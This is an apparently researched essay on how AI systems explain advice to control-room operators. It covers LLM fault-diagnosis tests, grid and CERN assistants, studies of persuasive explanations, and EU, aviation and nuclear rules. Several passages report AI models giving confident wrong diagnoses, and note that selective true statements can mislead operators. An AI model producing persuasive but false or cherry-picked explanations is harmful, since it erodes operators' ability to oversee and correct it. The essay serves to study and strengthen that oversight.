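The written diagnosis can be much more useful than the six numbers. In one fault, the flow of a feed containing components A and C fell by 8.9% while the control system's setting for that feed rose by 13.1%. OpenAI's o1-preview model correctly explained that the supply pressure had dropped, so raising the setting did not bring in more feed. An operator could check this by looking at the supply pressure.

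### Seen and unseen faults

Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4o and o1-preview on 15 faults, of which the statistical method detected 11. The models received a list of all 15 causes in one test, to represent faults that had occurred at the plant before, and no list in the other, to represent new faults.

| Faults diagnosed, of 11 detected | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| With the list, correct cause among three answers | 7 | 9 |
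| With the list, correct cause given first | 4 | 5 |
| Without the list, correct or related cause among three answers | 8 | 8 |

The middle row, which I counted from the published answers, shows that an operator who acted on the first diagnosis would have been wrong more often than right. GPT-4o also included the loss of feed A among its three answers for all 11 faults. The scoring was generous because closely related causes counted as correct. For a sticking valve in the reactor's cooling water line, GPT-4o received credit for naming the temperature of the incoming water, although a field operator would have to inspect different equipment for each cause.

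The similar result for unseen faults doesn't show that the models can diagnose something entirely new. The answers only had to be related to the true cause, and some were as vague as "Control System Malfunction". The models may also have seen descriptions of these faults in training, since descriptions of this benchmark have been public for decades.

The wrong diagnoses could be as convincing as the right ones. In one fault, the temperature of a feed was varying randomly. Given the list of causes, o1-preview attributed the changes to a slowing reaction and described in detail how the control system added reactant and steam to compensate. When the reaction really was drifting and the model had no list, it attributed the changes to a shortage of feed D. Both wrong accounts explained all six changes, as did its correct account of the pressure loss, so an operator couldn't have told which accounts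 were right by how complete they were.

Newer models reason much better than these two, but they could do little with the same six numbers because the statistical method had not selected variables directly linked to the true cause. They would also need to look up other readings or test their diagnosis, for example by simulating a slower reaction and comparing the result with the other 47 variables.

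### Assistants that run simulations

Some newer assistants for electricity grids can run simulations. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes one at RTE, the French transmission grid company. An engineer might ask what would happen if a particular line failed. One AI agent proposes a plan, the engineer approves it, and other agents load the grid model, run the simulation and summarise any violated limits.

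The assistant gets its line loads from RTE's own simulation software instead of estimating them from patterns in text. The software keeps the state of the grid model between steps, so a later question can build on an earlier change. It can also export the work as a script that another engineer could run to check the result.

The summary can still be wrong if the agents simulate the wrong line or use an old forecast. The software also filters out results that don't breach a limit, to keep the output short enough for the language model. The summary could therefore omit a line at 99% of its limit, which a dispatcher might want to know about. The full results remain available, but the dispatcher has to think to request them.

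In preliminary tests, the assistant completed multi-step failure analyses on standard test grids and on RTE grids of realistic size. Picault and Goubet note that most demonstrations of similar assistants use simplified cases. They plan to measure their assistant's accuracy and run user studies, but have done neither yet. The assistant is meant for grid studies, where engineers have more time than a dispatcher does during an incident.

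### A proposed assistant at CERN

*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) suggests tying advice to documents. The FIT detector tells the ALICE experiment at CERN when particles have collided, and the experiment can't collect physics data without it. When something fails, operators have to combine alarms, trends, logs and procedures under time pressure.

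The assistant would search approved documents and past incidents, then show the document number, version and date with each answer. Experts would decide how long each document stays valid and retire or mark outdated ones. Separate software would rate the severity of an incident, and the language model could use this rating to phrase its advice but couldn't change the rating. At first the assistant would only read data. Later it could propose certain approved commands, but an operator would have to confirm them and conventional software would check them against the state of the equipment.

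After laboratory tests, Mermer and colleagues would evaluate the assistant in a control room pilot:

| Planned measure | How they would collect it | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of suggestions | Operators mark each one correct, partially correct or incorrect | A convincing but wrong suggestion may get a good mark |
| Time to diagnose | Compare incidents with and without the assistant | Operators may use it for different kinds of incident |
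| Manual interventions per shift | Count operators' commands | Fewer commands could mean missed problems |
| Response time | Log each request; 95% should take no more than a few seconds | A fast answer may still be wrong |
| Workload, stress and trust | Questionnaires, calls to experts and alarm response times | Operators may trust wrong advice |

The pilot would be more informative if experts scored each suggestion after confirming the cause. The planned measures don't count how often operators follow wrong advice, although the logs of suggestions and commands would make this possible.

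### When reasons persuade

The May 2026 experiment on persuasive explanations shows why that count matters. It recruited 320 people online, 40 for each combination of two tasks and four displays. Each person judged either whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, either alone or with an explanation in one of the three styles. Each person decided 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

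The explanations did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.44). People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The increase was borderline for the persuasive version, and extreme persuasion seemed to work less well, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. An exploratory analysis found that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

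About 31% of the people who saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation were more accurate than the AI, compared with 23% of those who saw either persuasive version. This difference was not significant. People who saw the extreme version also took longer to decide after reading it. Control room operators know far more about their plant than these participants knew about the cases, but they rarely get such quick feedback on each decision.

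*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a field experiment. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 submissions to a global health challenge run by MIT Solve, a platform for social innovation. They made 3,002 decisions, either without AI, with GPT-4's recommendations alone, or with the same recommendations and written reasons. The reasons made evaluators follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions.

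According to the earlier version of the paper, evaluators followed recommendations based on subjective criteria 12 percentage points more often when they saw reasons. Reasons made no significant difference for objective criteria, which evaluators could check against facts in the submission. Evaluators who looked more closely at a recommendation to reject on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it. This fits the idea that reasons are most persuasive where they are hardest to check, although evaluators who already had doubts may have looked more closely.

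In both versions, adding reasons to the AI's recommendation brought no improvement. The versions differ on whether recommendations with reasons were better than no AI. The 2025 conference paper reports that evaluators did better with AI than without it, whether or not it gave reasons. An updated abstract for a November 2026 seminar by TECHNIS, a research network on innovation, reports an improvement only for recommendations without reasons. It also reports that reasons led evaluators to reject substantially more good submissions.

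In the experiment by Cohen and colleagues, written reasons did help with the logic questions, where readers could check the reasons against the question. An operator would need the software to supply something similar to check written reasons against.

### Making the text checkable

Each statement in a written explanation should have a source that the operator can open, such as a measurement, a simulation run, a procedure or a past case. For the steam cut, the text might look like this, with invented sources:

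| Statement | Source | What the operator can check |
|---|---|---|
| The top product contains 0.86% heavy components. | Analyser reading, 14:05 | The latest laboratory sample |
| Cutting the steam to 9.5 tonnes an hour should bring the product to 0.80%. | Simulation run 212 | The feed and reflux it assumed, and the run without the cut |
| Keep the reflux constant during the change. | Procedure 4.3, version 7 | Whether this version is current |
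| A similar cut worked on 3 March. | Shift log | Whether the feed and equipment were the same |
| The feed has probably become heavier. | None, unconfirmed | A feed sample |

Conventional software should insert the numbers directly and check that each source exists and is current. Operators shouldn't have to do this, and they might miss a mistake. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), which included a study with 216 participants, warns that both people and language models may struggle to spot false information in explanations.

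Causal claims are harder for software to check. In FaultExplainer's wrong diagnoses, the six readings were real, but the explanation connecting them was false. Citing a source for each reading would have made those diagnoses look even more trustworthy. A proposed cause therefore needs a test that could prove it wrong, such as a simulation that predicts readings the model hasn't seen. The explanation should also report any readings that don't fit, because a model can mislead an operator with true statements if it selects only those that support its conclusion.

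There is still no evidence that operators make better decisions with text like this. Khan and colleagues judged FaultExplainer's explanations themselves, RTE's user studies are still to come, and the CERN assistant is a proposal. *Intelligent Manufacturing Support* (2025) reports an informal study in which three people with experience of manufacturing equipment at Oak Ridge National Laboratory rated an assistant's answers to six prepared questions, but the study did not test their decisions.

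A test could show operators a mix of right and wrong recommendations and compare four groups: one sees no reasons, one sees ordinary written reasons, one sees reasons linked to their sources, and one sees the same facts in a fixed template, without a language model. The test should include the template group because a plant has little reason to accept the risk of invented claims if a template works just as well. In a few of the wrong recommendations, every source should be real but the diagnosis false.

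## What do laws and safety regulators require an explanation to contain?

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to explain how to interpret and use the output, but they can put most of that explanation in a manual. European aviation guidance calls for more information when the operator is making the decision. Nuclear regulators have published principles but haven't listed what an explanation must contain. None of these documents clearly requires an AI system to show what will happen if the operator follows its advice.

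### Instructions and oversight under the AI Act

Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name. The organisation that uses the system, such as a grid company, is the deployer. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, "operator" means a business in the supply chain, such as a provider, deployer, importer or distributor, so it does not refer to an employee in a control room.

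Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It also lists what the instructions for use must contain. The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the text as it stood in late July 2026. The examples below are invented and assume that the Act treats the AI for the larger distillation column as high-risk.

| What the instructions must contain | When | Example for the column |
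|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Always | Steam advice at feed rates of 80–120 t/h |
| Tested accuracy, and known circumstances that may affect it | Always | Average error of 0.04 points, higher with one condenser out |
| Circumstances that may endanger health or safety | Always | Extra steam could overpressure the column if cooling fails |
| Oversight measures, including aids to interpreting the output | Always | A trend display and a way to switch off the advice |
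| The system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output | "Where applicable" | Attribution scores on request |
| Requirements for input data, or information about the training data | "When appropriate" | Weekly calibration of the analyser |
| Information for interpreting the output and using it appropriately | "Where applicable" | Forecasts are for one hour ahead |

The fifth item requires the provider to describe any features that help explain the output, but it doesn't clearly require the system to have such features. A regulator could still argue that a system without them fails the general standard.

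Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies, in the wording that the data protection firm DATUREX reproduces. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for overreliance, particularly with systems that give recommendations. Under the rest of the article, they must be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. These requirements apply only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

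Suppose the column is running at 130 tonnes an hour and the screen shows only the advice to cut the steam. The manual gives the tested range as 80 to 120, so the provider has met the specific requirement in Article 13. It is debatable whether it has met Article 14. An operator who remembers the range from the manual can notice the problem, but a warning on the screen would be a much better way to enable operators to detect anomalies.

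Article 86 of the Act gives people affected by an individual decision, such as someone refused a loan, a right to an explanation of that decision. It explicitly excludes critical infrastructure.

### Which industrial systems are high-risk?

An industrial AI system can count as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It can also count if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as pressure equipment, or is itself such a product, provided the product needs an independent assessment before sale.

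The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A system used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency or quality control no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

Chemical plants are not on the infrastructure list, and the steam cut is meant to protect product purity. The column's AI would therefore probably not be high-risk, and Articles 13 and 14 would not apply to it. That could change if engineers used the same system to keep the column's pressure within safe limits.

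For electricity grids, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples to accompany its draft guidelines:

| System | High-risk? | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | Supports critical functions |
| Detects anomalies for a person to check | No | Only enriches the decision |
| Warns of a coming outage so that the control room can switch loads | No | One precaution among several |
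| Acts as an assistant that recommends and predicts energy consumption | No | No direct safety function |
| Forecasts imbalances over, for example, 15 minutes | No | No direct link to harm |

The first two rows are hard to tell apart, because in both cases a person receives the anomalies and decides what to do. The Commission also draws opposite conclusions from the fact that people can work without a system. Bridge managers don't need the system that detects heavy loads on weak bridges to do their work, and the Commission treats it as high-risk because this makes it an additional safety component. Yet the outage warning is not high-risk, partly because the grid can operate safely without it.

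The Commission argues that a false outage warning does not cause an outage. That is true of the warning itself, but a dispatcher may respond by switching loads unnecessarily, and one who has come to rely on the system may miss an outage it fails to predict. The problem is more direct with a tool such as GridOptions, which recommends switching plans, because following bad advice could overload a line. GridOptions would probably still fall outside the high-risk class if the Commission saw it as an optimisation tool backed by separate safety checks. The law firm McCann FitzGerald calls the infrastructure category a "narrow gateway" in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*.

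Much AI advice may therefore fall outside the Act's explanation duties because a person makes the final decision, even though that person needs the explanation.

### When the duties begin

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed infrastructure and a year later for regulated products, but the Digital Omnibus postponed both dates:

| Use | Date |
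|---|---|
| Safety components in the listed infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products, such as pressure equipment | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | By 2 August 2028, through new requirements in the EU's machinery law |
| Civil aviation | No fixed date; new aviation rules must take the Act's requirements into account |

The delay happened partly because European standards bodies had missed their deadlines. Companies that follow these bodies' standards can presume that they comply with the law. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems has appeared, and it covers how providers manage quality. A company designing a control room display still has no official standard for applying Articles 13 and 14.

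Many systems will also be exempt from the duties because of their age. If a provider sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date, the provider can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. The amendment's explanation of this rule doesn't settle whether retraining counts as a design change, which matters for industrial models because engineers may retrain them whenever the plant changes.

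### Pilots and controllers

Earlier guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes two kinds of explainability by audience. "Development & post-ops" explainability is for developers, certification staff and, after an accident, investigators. It covers how the model reached its results and which data the system must record so that someone can reconstruct its behaviour. Operational explainability is for pilots and controllers while they work.

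Under the 2024 version of the guidance, a concept paper on machine learning, designers should work out which explanation the user needs for each relevant output. The explanation should be clear and timely, with a level of detail that suits the task and the user's expertise. It should help the user judge whether the proposed decision or action is appropriate. The user should also be able to ask for more.

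According to the paper, the system should also monitor whether its inputs are within the limits its designers can vouch for, notify users when they are not, and indicate the level of confidence in its output. An air traffic controller who receives a proposed route would then learn, for example, that today's traffic is denser than any in the tests, without having to remember the limit from a manual.

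EASA's 2026 paper on its approach to AI in aviation is less specific. It describes explainability as the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs, at a level that fits the operational context. It adds that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

Neither text expressly requires a forecast of what the advice will do. An older certification rule for large aeroplanes, CS 25.1302, comes closer by requiring cockpit equipment to make the crew aware of how their actions affect the aircraft, where safe operation depends on that awareness. The rule applies to cockpit equipment in general and doesn't cover controllers. A designer could also satisfy it by showing the effect after the pilot has acted, which is too late to help the pilot decide whether to accept a recommendation.

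The guidance is not yet law. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) to apply the AI Act's high-risk requirements to aviation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that a second proposal will link these specifications to existing aviation rules. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September the agency was moving towards requirements for particular domains.

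### Nuclear control rooms

In September 2024 the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It recommends principles and creates no new legal requirements. The regulators suggest matching scrutiny to the consequences of the AI failing and to how much it does without human involvement. They also discuss human factors and the evidence that belongs in a safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe. The paper does not list what an operator should see with each recommendation.

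Under this scheme, an advisory system has little autonomy because the operator decides. The American regulator's 2023 strategic plan for AI similarly put systems that assist human decisions on the lowest of its four levels of AI use. The low ranking makes sense if operators reliably catch bad advice, but the experiments on explanations give little reason to assume they will. The joint paper's other criterion, the consequences of failure, could still justify close scrutiny of advice about cooling a reactor.

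US rules written after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident require new nuclear reactors to have a console that displays the plant's main safety measurements, shows trends on demand and indicates when the plant is approaching a limit. The rules don't cover AI advice, but the console gives operators a view of the plant that they can compare with that advice, provided the AI and the console don't depend on the same faulty instrument.

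### Comparing the requirements

| Content | AI Act, high-risk systems | EASA's 2024 guidance | Joint nuclear paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs behind the advice | Documentation only, and only where applicable | With the output, if the designer finds that users need it | Not specified |
| Predicted effects | Not required | Not expressly required | Not specified |
| Conditions | Documentation | Documentation, plus an indication when inputs leave the tested limits | A matter for the safety case |
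| Confidence | Tested accuracy, in the documentation | An indication with the output | No figure specified for each recommendation |

Of the three texts, only EASA's guidance asks for information about the conditions and confidence that apply to the present case. Under the AI Act, a provider can report that forecasts were wrong by 0.04 points on average in testing, but the column operator may never learn that today's forecast is much less certain.

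The table has no row for predicted effects, which pulp mill operators and Infineon engineers had asked for. One possible reason is that the AI Act covers hiring, credit and policing as well as power grids, and recruiters don't need a forecast of how a process will respond over the next hour. The future standards could add this requirement for industry, since it is hard to use a recommendation appropriately, as Article 13 requires, without knowing what effect it will have.

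### Complying on paper

A provider could meet much of Article 13 with an accurate manual that no operator reads. Article 14 has a similar weakness, because it asks providers to enable awareness of overreliance, but being aware of a bias doesn't prevent it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines this weakness and points out that the bias is also caused by the system's design and by working conditions at the deployer, which the provider may not control. It would be difficult to prove afterwards that an operator accepted bad advice because of the bias.

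A general notice may achieve little. Most of the pilots who saw only airport recommendations overlooked the diverted traffic despite a briefing on the tool's limits, and a sentence about automation bias in a manual would probably help even less than that briefing.

Documentation is still worth requiring. Plant engineers can't program a warning for feed rates above 120 tonnes an hour unless the provider has told them that testing stopped there. A buyer can compare the stated accuracy of two products, and an investigator can check whether the provider knew about a weakness. Documentation helps the operator only if someone at the plant turns it into a display, a procedure or training.

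Requiring all four kinds of content with every recommendation would not solve the problem either. Some explanations have made people accept more wrong advice, and a full page is useless during an alarm flood. Before approving a system, regulators could instead have the provider give trained operators a mix of good and bad recommendations in a simulator and report how many of each the operators accepted.

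Article 14 offers a legal basis for such a test. It requires that people be enabled to detect anomalies and override the output, and a provider can't show this with a manual alone. The test would be expensive for a small provider, but standards bodies could limit the cost by reserving it for systems whose bad advice could injure someone and by letting providers of similar systems share scenarios.
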